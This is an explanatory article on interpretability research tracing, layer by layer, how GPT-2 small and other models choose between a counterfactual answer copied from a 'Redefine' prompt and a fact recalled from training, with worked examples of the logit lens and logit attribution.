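# Layer-by-layer tracing of copied counterfactual answers and recalled facts in language models

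## What are the two competing answers, and how can a model produce each?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It can draw on associations from its training data and on the text of the prompt itself. The two usually agree. Researchers who study the inner workings of models can make them disagree on purpose, with a prompt such as this one:

> Redefine: The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in

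The *base prompt* is an incomplete sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Adding "Redefine:" and the false statement "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" before it makes a *Redefine prompt*. A model can complete this prompt with "Paris", the *factual token*, by recalling the true answer from training, or with "Rome", the *counterfactual token*, by copying it from the false statement.

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) assembled 10,000 such prompts for each of two models and tracked the scores of both answers through the models' layers. Their example uses the iPhone, with "Apple" as the true developer and "Google" as the false one. The Eiffel Tower prompt has the same form.

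Three positions in the prompt matter for the tracing. The *subject position* covers the tokens that name the subject, "Eiffel Tower", which appear once in each of the two sentences. The *attribute position* is where "Rome" appears. The *last position* is the second "in", the final token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

### The parts of a transformer

Both models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, are transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer first splits text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name may take several.

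The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small and 32 in Pythia-6.9B. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", a small feed-forward network). Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that at any token position the vector after layer *l* is

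x(*l*) = x(*l*−1) + a(*l*) + m(*l*),

where a(*l*) is the output of the attention block and m(*l*) that of the MLP block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*. After the final layer the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A further step converts the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, researchers can work out how much each block put into it.

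An MLP block works on each position separately, while attention blocks move information from one position to another. Each attention block contains *attention heads* (12 per layer in GPT-2 small and 32 in Pythia-6.9B) that run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. For every position, a head assigns weights that sum to one across that position and all earlier ones. It multiplies a vector from each of those positions by its weight, sums the results, and adds the transformed total to the residual stream at the current position. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. Researchers name heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10.

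Elhage and colleagues stress that where an attention head attends is separate from what it does with the information. For example, two heads can both attend to "Rome", with one raising its logit and the other lowering it. Only attention moves information between positions, so whatever the model computes at "Eiffel Tower" or at "Rome" can affect the prediction only if heads carry it, directly or in stages, to the last position.

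### Copying from the prompt

A model can produce "Rome" by copying it from the prompt, without any stored information about Rome or the Eiffel Tower. In transformers with two layers and no MLP blocks, Elhage and colleagues found pairs of heads that repeat what followed the current token the last time it appeared. They named the head that does the copying an *induction head*. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) extends the search for this behaviour to larger models.

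On their account, a "previous-token head" in an earlier layer adds to each position information about the token just before it. The residual stream at the attribute position then holds "Rome" together with the information that "in" preceded it. At the last position, the current token is again "in", and an induction head in a later layer gives a large weight to positions that follow an earlier "in". It therefore attends to "Rome" and raises its logit. In general, the two heads complete [A][B] … [A] with [B]. A one-layer model cannot do this, because the induction head needs the previous-token head's output from an earlier layer.

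The rule applies to any A and B, so it works the same way when the statement is false. The Redefine prompt suits it unusually well because the second sentence repeats the first word for word up to the answer. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, a reproduction of the 2024 study, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) suspect that the models are just finishing a repeated sentence and do not treat "Redefine" as an instruction.

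Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, prefix matching and copying, which they test on random token sequences that occur twice in a row. Prefix matching means that the head attends to tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current or recent tokens. Copying means that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Random sequences rule out heads that merely attend to words likely to come next in ordinary prose. *Copying head* is a looser term for any head that raises the score of a token it attends to earlier in the prompt, regardless of the mechanism that directs its attention there.

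Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers over the course of training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. They proposed that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to use its context. They rate the evidence for this as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only correlational in large models with MLP blocks. The Redefine prompt requires only the literal repetition by which they define induction heads, not this broader role. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) still describes the induction head as a two-layer mechanism that emerges abruptly during training.

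### Recalling from training

"Paris" appears nowhere in the prompt, so it must come from the model's weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find out where. They ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" through GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They then added random noise to the vectors of the subject tokens, which damaged the prediction, and restored the original vector at one position and one layer at a time. If restoring a vector brought back the right answer, that position and layer mattered for recall.

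Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector after layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the output of the MLP blocks at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall stored properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position.

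In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied the transfer more closely in the same 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each model they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, and they arrived at a three-step account.

1. **Enrichment.** Early MLP blocks add many associated words to the vector at the last subject token. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens in that vector included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the intermediate and upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the early MLP blocks, ten layers at a time, cut that share by about 88%; cancelling attention blocks cut it by less than 30%.
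2. **Relation.** Information from the rest of the sentence ("is in", for the Eiffel Tower) reaches the last position. When the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the non-subject tokens, the probability of the answer fell by 35–45%. The layers where this blocking hurt most came before those where blocking the subject did.
3. **Extraction.** Heads in the upper layers attend from the last position to the enriched subject and add the particular attribute that the relation calls for. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

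The extraction step does more than pass along whatever is most prominent in the subject's vector. When the final answer was the top token in an attention block's output, it ranked only about 1,000th on average in the vector at the subject. Attention blocks produced the answer as their top token in at least one layer for 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks, so attention does most, but not all, of the extraction. On this account, early layers in the running example add associations such as France, iron and Paris to the second "Tower", and later heads select "Paris" because a place should complete the sentence.

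Meng and colleagues place the stored fact in the middle MLP layers and say that attention moves it, whereas Geva and colleagues find the enrichment already in the lower MLP layers. Geva and colleagues also find that some attention heads encode the link between subject and attribute in their own weights, in 30.2% of the extraction cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT-based models but reports that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, factual associations sit more in attention than in the MLP blocks. The standard account is therefore a reasonable starting point for GPT-2 small, but less safe as a description of transformers in general.

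### How the test works

The statements come from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues made to test methods for editing a model's stored facts. Each record gives a subject, a relation, the true attribute and a false one, for instance the town of Wallmerod with "Germany" and "Belgium". The false attributes start out with low scores compared with the true ones, so a high score for the counterfactual token after a Redefine prompt is hard to explain except by its appearance in the prompt.

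Ortu and colleagues kept only examples that met two conditions: the attributes had to be single tokens, and the model had to complete the base prompt with the factual token. They drew 10,000 at random for each model. (They give the pool as 219,180 examples, ten times the number of CounterFact records, without explaining the difference.) Each prompt then follows one template:

> Redefine: [subject] [relation] [counterfactual token]. [subject] [relation]

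The condition on the base prompt is meant to ensure that the model has a fact to recall. If a model would not answer "Paris" even without the false statement, its answer "Rome" is not evidence of competition between the two. Dotsinski and colleagues found that nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts in the published data fail this condition, and that some subjects' names contain the true answer.

Ortu and colleagues say they use single-token answers for simplicity of implementation, but the restriction also makes the two answers directly comparable. A model has one logit per vocabulary token, so a single-token answer has one score at each point in the network. Researchers can compute the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" from the same vector, at the same position and layer, and subtract one from the other. An answer of several tokens has no single score, because the model would generate it one token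 at a time, each from a new last position. Its first token might also begin other words, or even both answers.

### The claim about late layers

Ortu and colleagues conclude from the scores of the two tokens that both mechanisms and their competition "take place in late, but not early layers". Reproductions in 2025 broadly support their findings. *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, which covers GPT-2, reports that the competition emerges "predominantly in later layers". Dotsinski and colleagues recovered the main findings on GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B after cleaning the data.

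The claim is puzzling given the account of recall, though. If early MLP layers add the subject's attributes to its representation, then much of the computation behind "Paris" is finished before the late layers begin. Copying also has an early step, since a previous-token head must act before an induction head can. The claim could mean only that the scores of the two answers diverge late at the last position, where attention delivers both. It could also mean that the early layers have little effect on which answer wins, but that is a much stronger statement and does not follow from the first.

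## How are internal states turned into scores for the two answers?

A transformer computes logits only once, from the residual stream after its last layer. To find out when "Rome" starts to score higher than "Paris", researchers need scores for both tokens at earlier points in the model. Ortu and colleagues use the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream after each layer. They also use *logit attribution*, which splits a token's score into the amounts that individual blocks and attention heads add to it.

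### The logit lens

In the running sum x(*l*) = x(*l*−1) + a(*l*) + m(*l*), the layer number *l* goes from 1 to L, and x(0) is the vector for the token before the first layer. (Head names count from zero, so L10H7 sits in the layer with *l* = 11.) In GPT-2, the attention block computes a(*l*) from norm(x(*l*−1)), and the MLP block computes m(*l*) from norm(x(*l*−1) + a(*l*)). The function norm is layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, write as

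norm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β.

Here, μ is the mean of the vector's entries, and σ is their standard deviation, with a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The vectors γ and β hold weights learned in training, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

After the last layer, the model computes its logits as W_U · norm(x(L)), where W_U is the unembedding matrix. This matrix holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and a token's logit, or score, is the dot product of its vector with norm(x(L)). The scores of "Rome" and "Paris" therefore measure how far the stream points in each token's direction.

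In 2020 a pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, proposed applying this step to earlier layers as well and called the method the logit lens:

logits at layer *l* = W_U · norm(x(*l*)).

Ortu and colleagues apply the last layer's normalisation to the vector, whichever layer it comes from. The result is the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing. This is reasonable to try because every layer adds to the same running sum, but the scores can be misleading in early layers.

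The formula works at every token position, but the meaning of the scores depends on the position. At the last position, the scores are a provisional answer to the prompt. At "Tower", the model would use the vector to predict the word after "Tower", so a high score for "Paris" there indicates only that the vector contains something that points towards "Paris".

Dotsinski and colleagues omit norm from their printed formula, although they use the same software library as the original study. Taken literally, the formula would put scores from different layers on different scales, because longer vectors produce larger dot products.

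### Splitting a score by block and head

The stream after the last layer is the sum of everything that went into it:

x(L) = x(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L).

Without the normalisation, the dot product with u, the vector for "Rome" in W_U, splits in the same way, so each block contributes u · a(*l*) or u · m(*l*) to the score. The same calculation with the vector for "Paris" gives each block's contribution to the score for "Paris".

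One share comes from x(0), the vector before any layer has run. At the last position of the Redefine prompt, it represents only the token "in" and its place in the sequence. Elhage and colleagues find that this direct path from input to output mostly captures which words tend to follow the current word, regardless of the rest of the text.

The lens gives the score difference accumulated up to each layer, and attribution gives each component's contribution to it. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the software library used in these studies, applies both to GPT-2 small on a different task. The prompts resemble "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary" and not "John". Under the lens, the two names score about the same until layer 7. Almost all of the lead for "Mary" appears at the attention block of layer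 9, and it shrinks afterwards. Attribution likewise gives a large positive contribution for attention in layer 9, negative ones for attention in layers 10 and 11, and very little for the MLP blocks.

Splitting an attention block into heads takes one more step. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces a vector of 64 numbers at every position. The model joins these end to end into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_O. This multiplication seems to mix the heads, so that no single head has an output to score. Elhage and colleagues show that it does not. If one cuts W_O into 12 slices of 64 columns, one for each head, then

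W_O · [r1, r2, …, r12] = W_O1 · r1 + W_O2 · r2 + … + W_O12 · r12,

where r1 is the first head's vector and W_O1 its slice of the matrix. Each term on the right is a full vector of 768 numbers, so its dot product with the vector for "Rome" or "Paris" gives that head's share of the score. Any bias term in the output step belongs to the block as a whole and to no head.

A head's vector r is an attention-weighted sum, so its share of the score for "Rome" splits further into one amount for each position the head attends to. If the head gives the attribute position a weight of 0.6, that position contributes 0.6 times what it would at a weight of 1. Researchers can therefore adjust a head's contribution by changing a single attention weight.

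Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used this procedure on prompts very similar to the Redefine prompt. Each prompt stated a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for that country's capital. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers of 16 heads, so attribution produces 384 pairs of scores for each prompt. For each head, they subtracted one score from the other to find which heads favour the stated answer and which favour the memorised one.

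### Why researchers compare the scores by subtraction

The *margin* is the counterfactual token's logit minus the factual token's. For the running example it is

margin = logit("Rome") − logit("Paris").

A positive margin means "Rome" has the higher score. The same subtraction works for a lens reading, a block or a head. For a block or head, a positive value means that component pushes the model towards the copied answer.

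A single logit has no fixed meaning, because of the way the model turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of these powers over the whole vocabulary:

P("Rome") = e^logit("Rome") / (sum of e^logit over all tokens).

Adding a constant *c* to every logit multiplies both the top and the bottom of this fraction by e^*c*, so the probability stays the same. A block that adds 3 to "Rome", "Paris" and every other token has no effect on the prediction, although the logit of "Paris" has gone up by 3. Differences between logits do not change when every logit shifts by the same amount, and they translate directly into odds:

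P("Rome") / P("Paris") = e^margin.

When the margin is zero, the two answers are equally likely. In the TransformerLens tutorial, the average margin of the right name over the wrong one is about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely.

Subtraction also removes influences that the two answers share. For example, when the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", some of its computation favors place names in general, which raises the scores of both "Rome" and "Paris". However, the margin contains no information about other tokens, so "Rome" can lead "Paris" by a wide margin while "the" scores higher than both. To avoid this, Dotsinski and colleagues keep only the Redefine prompts for which the model's top prediction is one of the two answers.

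### A toy example

The numbers below are invented, and the example ignores normalisation. In an imaginary model, three components matter: a copying head, then an MLP block, then a copy-suppressing head. Both answers start with a score of 0.2.

| Component | Adds to "Paris" | Adds to "Rome" | Total for "Paris" | Total for "Rome" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
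| Copying head | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| MLP block | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Copy-suppressing head | 0 | −1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

The two "Adds to" columns show logit attribution, and the totals are the scores the lens would give after each component. The final margin is 0.5, so the odds of "Rome" over "Paris" are e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1. The MLP block raises both scores, but it raises "Paris" by 0.3 more, so the margin falls.

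Suppose a researcher doubles the output of the copy-suppressing head. The head then lowers the score of "Rome" by 2.2 instead of 1.1, which leaves it at 0.6. The score of "Paris", the true answer, stays at 1.2, so "Paris" is now favored by odds of about 1.82 to 1. Its probability has risen only because the score of "Rome" has fallen.

The margin alone cannot show whether a head suppresses the copied answer or promotes the fact. Adding 0 to "Paris" and −1.1 to "Rome" changes the margin by the same amount as adding 1.1 to "Paris" and 0 to "Rome". The difference shows up in the rest of the vocabulary. If the head lowers only "Rome" and leaves nearly all other tokens at about zero, it suppresses the copied answer. If it lowers "Rome" and nearly everything else by 1.1 but leaves "Paris" unchanged, it promotes the fact, because adding 1.1 to every logit changes no probabilities and makes this almost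 the same as raising "Paris" alone.

### How the final normalisation disturbs the sum

A real model applies LayerNorm to the stream before computing the logits. Most of its steps don't interfere with attribution. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are linear, so they apply to each contribution separately. The vector β adds a fixed amount to each token's score whatever the prompt. This amount can be considerable. In the TransformerLens tutorial, it raises "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary". The tutorial cancels this effect by using every prompt twice, with the two names swapped. Ortu and colleagues describe no such pairing for the Redefine prompts.

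Dividing by σ causes the trouble, because σ depends on every contribution to the stream. The usual remedy is to run the model once, record σ at the end and treat it as a constant. The contributions then add up exactly to the final logits, apart from the fixed amount from β. Since σ is positive, dividing by it does not change the contributions' signs or their order of size. The tutorial applies the same recorded σ to its lens readings, so neighbouring readings differ by exactly what the block between them added. Ortu and colleagues' lens formula normalises the stream afresh at each layer, but their formulas for block and head scores include no normalisation. As written, their block scores do not add up to their layer curve.

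Using a recorded σ still gives the wrong scores for the model without a given head, because removing the head would change σ. In the toy example, let σ be 1 with the copy-suppressing head in place and 0.8 without it. Without the head, the totals are 1.2 for "Paris" and 2.8 for "Rome", which become 1.5 and 3.5 after division by 0.8. The head therefore lowers "Rome" by 1.8, whereas attribution gives 1.1. It also lowers "Paris" by 0.3, although it adds nothing in the "Paris" direction.

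Baroni and colleagues measured the size of this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They subtracted each head's output from the stream after the last layer, normalised again and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token. They compared this change with the head's attribution score over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, and the average gap was about 49% of the average size of the real change. They also fine-tuned a version of the model with a constant in place of σ, which reduced the gap to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning left it at about 58%, so the improvement comes from removing the normalisation. The altered model predicts text almost as well as the original, but its scores are exact only for its own heads and not for those of GPT-2 small.

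The 49% figure is for single logits and does not directly apply to margins. The error in a head's score equals the total from all other components multiplied by the change in 1/σ. In the toy example, this is 2.8 × 0.25 = 0.7 for "Rome", but only 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.4 for the margin. The logits of two plausible answers are often large and close together. On one prompt in the tutorial, "Mary" scores 18.09 and "John" 15.35, a difference of 2.74. The absolute error should therefore be smaller for a margin. The relative error may not be smaller, because a head's effect on the margin may also be small.

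### Direct and indirect effects

Attribution counts only what a component adds to the stream directly. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, puts this in one line. If a is a head's output and R(a) stands for everything that the later parts of the model compute, then, leaving normalisation aside,

logits = W_U · a + W_U · R(a).

The first term is the head's *direct effect*, which attribution measures. Later blocks also take the head's output as part of their input, so R(a) changes when a changes. The resulting change in the second term is the head's *indirect effect*, which attribution credits to the later blocks.

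A head's direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the copy-suppressing head in the toy example lowers "Rome" only because the copying head has raised it. By attribution, the copying head adds 1.9 to the margin. But if a researcher removes the copying head, the copy-suppressing head has nothing to suppress and adds zero. "Paris" ends at 1.1 and "Rome" at 0.8, so the margin falls from 0.5 to −0.3. The copying head's full effect is therefore 0.8, the sum of a direct effect of 1.9 and an indirect effect of −1.1.

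Some components affect the answer only indirectly. The previous-token head's output at the attribute position never enters the output step for the last position, so attribution gives it a score of zero, even though the induction head could not find "Rome" without it. The same is true of early MLP blocks that enrich the vector at "Tower". A near-zero score for an early layer therefore doesn't show that the layer is irrelevant to the answer.

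A high score can be just as misleading if later heads erase the output being scored. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer transformer in which this happens to an early head, L0H2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 add vectors that point against L0H2's output, and together they remove about 91% of it. The erasure largely stopped when the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from what these heads use to compute their own outputs. On ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the contribution that attribution assigned to L0H2.

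Janiak and his co-authors then wrote prompts to exploit this, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Attribution scores L0H2 as favouring "bottom" over "top". They replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and its score hardly changed, so the head had not worked out the answer from the sentence. Four other heads with high scores lost most of their apparent contribution under the same test, as they should if they used the prompt.

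This is one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues note that averaging over prompts with different answers can cancel such false credit. The Redefine data has thousands of prompts with varied answers, which gives some protection against this error. Janiak and colleagues still recommend combining attribution with *activation patching*, in which a researcher replaces one internal vector with its value from another run, then lets the rest of the model run. Because later layers respond to the replacement, the result includes indirect effects.

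### The crossing layer

For a single prompt, the lens gives one margin per layer at the last position. The *crossing layer* is the layer where this margin last switches to its final sign, from either zero or the opposite sign. If no such switch occurs, the prompt has no crossing layer. In the toy example, the margin becomes positive at the copying head and stays positive, so the crossing is in that head's layer. With the copy-suppressing head doubled, the margin turns negative at the last component, so the crossing moves there.

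Published layer curves usually show averages over many prompts, and an average can cross zero at a layer where most prompts do not. Here are invented margins for three prompts in a model with four layers:

| Prompt | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Crossing layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.6 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 1 |
| B | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| C | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −1.5 | none |
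| Average | −0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 |

On average, the copied answer scores higher than the fact from layer 1 and its lead grows steadily, but only prompt A shows this pattern. For prompt B, the fact scores higher until the last layer, and for prompt C it scores higher throughout. The average follows A because A has the largest margins.

Real prompts vary enough for this to matter. The average lead of 3.55 in the TransformerLens tutorial comes from eight prompts of the same simple form, with leads from 1.72 to 5.77. Yu and colleagues plotted head scores for 20 randomly chosen prompts about capitals and found values from −10 to 4, with different heads standing out on different prompts. Ortu and colleagues plot the average logit of each answer by layer. Subtracting one average from the other gives the correct average margin, but it doesn't show the crossing layers of individual prompts.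 Counting the prompts with a positive margin at each layer would reveal more. In the invented example, that count is zero at layer 0, one at layers 1 and 2, and two at layer 3.

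## At which layers does the copied answer pull ahead?

In GPT-2 small, "Rome" and "Paris" have similar scores at the last position through the first five of the model's twelve layers. After that, "Rome" pulls ahead, and attention blocks contribute most of its lead. Ortu and colleagues found this by applying the logit lens to 10,000 Redefine prompts, and later researchers replicated it in the same model. In two larger models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the change happens later and over more layers.

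### The two scores in GPT-2 small

At the last position, the average logit of each answer rises from below 1 in the early layers to about 15 after the final layer. Ortu and colleagues describe both rises as monotonic and take this as a sign that copying and recall both grow stronger with depth. But much of the rise could come from a general preference for place names, which would raise both logits together, so only the margin between them shows whether one answer is gaining on the other.

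The margin is small at first. Ortu and colleagues report that stronger signs of the copied answer's lead begin "after the fifth layer", and that the lead then grows gradually. Layers are numbered from zero, so the first five are layers 0 to 4 and the lead starts to build in layer 5. Their analysis of individual blocks also shows that those in layers 0 to 4 add almost nothing to the margin.

At the output, the counterfactual token is more probable than the factual one for 96% of the prompts. One sentence in the paper mistakenly reports that the factual token wins in 96% of cases. But the same sentence says that the counterfactual token usually has the highest logit in the whole vocabulary, and a later passage says that the factual token wins in only 4% of cases.

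An appendix on token ranks is also easy to misread because its heading refers to the last position, while the caption of its plot refers to the attribute position. The caption is much more plausible. The text places the counterfactual token between 20th and 70th in the later layers, which can hardly be right for the last position, where that token usually ends up first.

The 96% counts wins regardless of size, so a prompt on which "Rome" leads by 0.1 contributes as much as one on which it leads by 10.

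### Which blocks build the lead

To find where the lead comes from, Ortu and colleagues applied logit attribution to each attention and MLP block at the last position. Dotsinski and colleagues repeated this on a cleaned set of prompts and obtained closely matching results. The figure for layer 11 below comes from Ortu and colleagues, and the two approximate peak values come from Dotsinski and colleagues.

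| Blocks in GPT-2 small | Average contribution to the margin |
|---|---|
| Attention and MLP, layers 0–4 | close to 0 |
| Attention, layers 7 and 9 (the peaks) | about 1.3 |
| MLP, highest value in any layer | about 0.7 |
| Attention, layer 11 (the last) | about −0.8 |

In almost every layer, the attention block changes the margin more than the MLP block does. This is expected, because only attention can carry "Rome" to the last position. A few heads produce most of the attention peaks.

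The MLP blocks' smaller contribution may be an indirect effect of copying, since a later MLP block may raise "Rome" further after an attention block has added it to the stream. The figures therefore show which blocks write the difference into the stream, but not how much of it would remain without the attention blocks.

The block scores leave out the final normalisation, so converting 1.3 into odds would be a mistake. Comparing blocks with each other is safer, because the missing division would scale all their scores on a given prompt by the same factor.

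The values near zero in layers 0 to 4 are also averages, so they don't rule out effects on individual prompts. For example, an early MLP block might raise "Rome" relative to "Paris" whenever the current word is "in". This would add to the margin on prompts where "Rome" is the false answer and subtract from it where "Rome" is the true one. If the dataset contained equal numbers of both, the average would be zero even though the block affected every prompt. Such a preference is neither copying nor recall, so it would not overturn the main result. Ortu and colleagues report a large variance for the later layers, where attention contributes most, and mention none for the early ones, which makes heavy cancellation in the early layers less likely.

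In the last layer, the attention block reduces the copied answer's margin by about 0.8, roughly 60% of what the attention block in layer 7 or layer 9 adds. Ortu and colleagues first suggest that this block brings factual information to the last position, in line with the late extraction step that Geva and colleagues described. When Ortu and colleagues analyze individual heads, they find another possible cause, a head in this layer that lowers the copied answer's score. The block's effect on the margin fits either explanation, because raising the score of "Paris" and lowering the score of "Rome" both reduce the margin. In most prompts, the reduction comes too late or is too small to change which answer wins.

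### Does the copied answer overtake the fact?

At the last position of GPT-2 small, "Paris" and "Rome" start about level on average and then separate, so "pull ahead" describes the copied answer better than "overtake". Neither Ortu and colleagues nor Dotsinski and colleagues report an early lead for "Paris" there. This fits the proposal by Geva and colleagues that heads in the upper layers bring the fact to the last position. If recall works that way, there is no particular reason to expect "Paris" to lead before those heads act.

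Individual prompts may behave differently from the average. Neither paper gives the distribution of crossing layers, so their results don't show how often the fact leads for some layers before the copied answer overtakes it.

Crossing layers would be hard to interpret in this model anyway. When two scores are nearly equal, a tiny change decides which is higher. Take a prompt with these invented margins:

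| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

If the margin stays positive afterwards, the crossing layer is 1, even though nearly all of the lead builds up from layer 5 onward. If the first value had been 0.1 instead of −0.1, the prompt would have no crossing layer. A more informative measure would be the first layer where the margin passes a fixed share of its final value, such as half.

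Ortu and colleagues report that the fact wins on 4.13% of prompts, or 413 of 10,000. On some of these, copying may have little effect, so that "Paris" leads throughout the later layers. On others, copying may succeed and "Rome" may lead until the last layer, where the attention block's average reduction of 0.8 would be enough to reverse a narrow lead. The average curves cannot distinguish between these cases.

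### A fault in the choice of prompts

Ortu and colleagues meant to keep only base prompts that the model completes with the factual token. Dotsinski and colleagues ran the base prompts and found that GPT-2 did so for 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts and Pythia for 9,137 of its 10,000.

For GPT-2 small, this leaves 4,821 prompts on which "Rome" may score higher than "Paris" because the model did not favour "Paris" in the first place. These prompts could inflate both the 96% figure and the average margin.

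The fault can have only a limited effect on the count of wins. In the published results, the fact wins on 413 of the original prompts. Even if all 413 were among the 5,179 prompts without the fault, the fact would win on only about 8% of those, and the copied answer would still win on more than 90%.

Dotsinski and colleagues then rebuilt the data. They combined the GPT-2 and Pythia prompts into one pool and selected from it separately for each model. A prompt had to meet two conditions:

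- the model's top prediction for the base prompt is the factual token;
- its top prediction for the Redefine prompt is either the factual or the counterfactual token.

GPT-2 small ended up with a set of 6,098 prompts, Pythia-6.9B with 10,697 and Llama 3.1 8B with 13,120. The GPT-2 set is larger than the 5,179 sound prompts in the original because the pool also contains Pythia prompts that GPT-2 small completes correctly. The researchers chose not to draw new prompts from CounterFact because they wanted to stay close to the original data.

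On the rebuilt set, GPT-2 small chose the fact for 304 prompts and the copied answer for 5,794. The fact's share is about 5%, close to the original 4%. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the second condition removes every prompt on which a third token ranks first. Both show that GPT-2 small nearly always copies, even when it would have given the true answer without the false statement.

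With the cleaned prompts, Dotsinski and colleagues again found almost no competition between the two answers in layers 0 to 4 and pronounced competition in layers 5 to 11. Missing knowledge therefore does not explain why the answers separate late.

Even with the repaired filter, a model can pass the first condition without recalling anything if the subject's name contains the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Such names are common in the GPT-2 data, where more than half of the prompts are about vehicles or computers. When the name contains the answer, the model can copy the true answer as well as the false one, so the curve for the factual token partly measures copying from the subject.

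### Repeating the measurement

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, re-ran the original experiments on the original datasets and report that most results matched. This is evidence that the code gives the same output when other people run it, but it doesn't test the choice of prompts, because they reused the same 10,000 prompts for each model, which they describe as ones the model answers correctly.

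Dotsinski and colleagues made more changes. The original code was spread over several branches, with scripts that needed substantial changes before they would run. They combined these and corrected coding errors that had caused mismatched results. They therefore confirmed the finding with new code, derived from the original, as well as with cleaner prompts.

*Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* tracks the two answers in GPT-2 using softmax-normalised logits in addition to raw logits. Softmax turns logits into probabilities. Applying it to the whole vocabulary at every layer gives the probability each answer would have if the model stopped there.

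Probabilities also depend on the logits of all the other tokens, which the margin leaves out. Each invented case below assumes 50,000 other tokens with a logit of zero, and the third adds one competitor, "the", with a logit of 17.

| Case | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "Paris" | Margin | Probability of "Rome" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.015% | 0.003% |
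| Late layer | 15 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 81% | 18% |
| Late layer, with "the" at 17 | 15 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 12% | 3% |

The margin is 1.5 in all three cases, so "Rome" is always about 4.5 times as likely as "Paris". But in the early layer, both answers are very unlikely to be the next word, and in the third case "Rome" is more likely than "Paris" but less likely than "the". A softmax over only the two answers would not show these differences, because it depends only on the margin.

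With this measure added, the competition in the reproduction still appears mainly in later layers, and attention blocks drive it. This is useful support for a late start, but measuring probability over the whole vocabulary makes any competition look late. Both curves stay near zero until at least one answer comes close to the top of the vocabulary, so an early margin of 1.5 would be invisible on such a plot. The finding that blocks in layers 0 to 4 barely change the margin is better evidence because it does not have this weakness.

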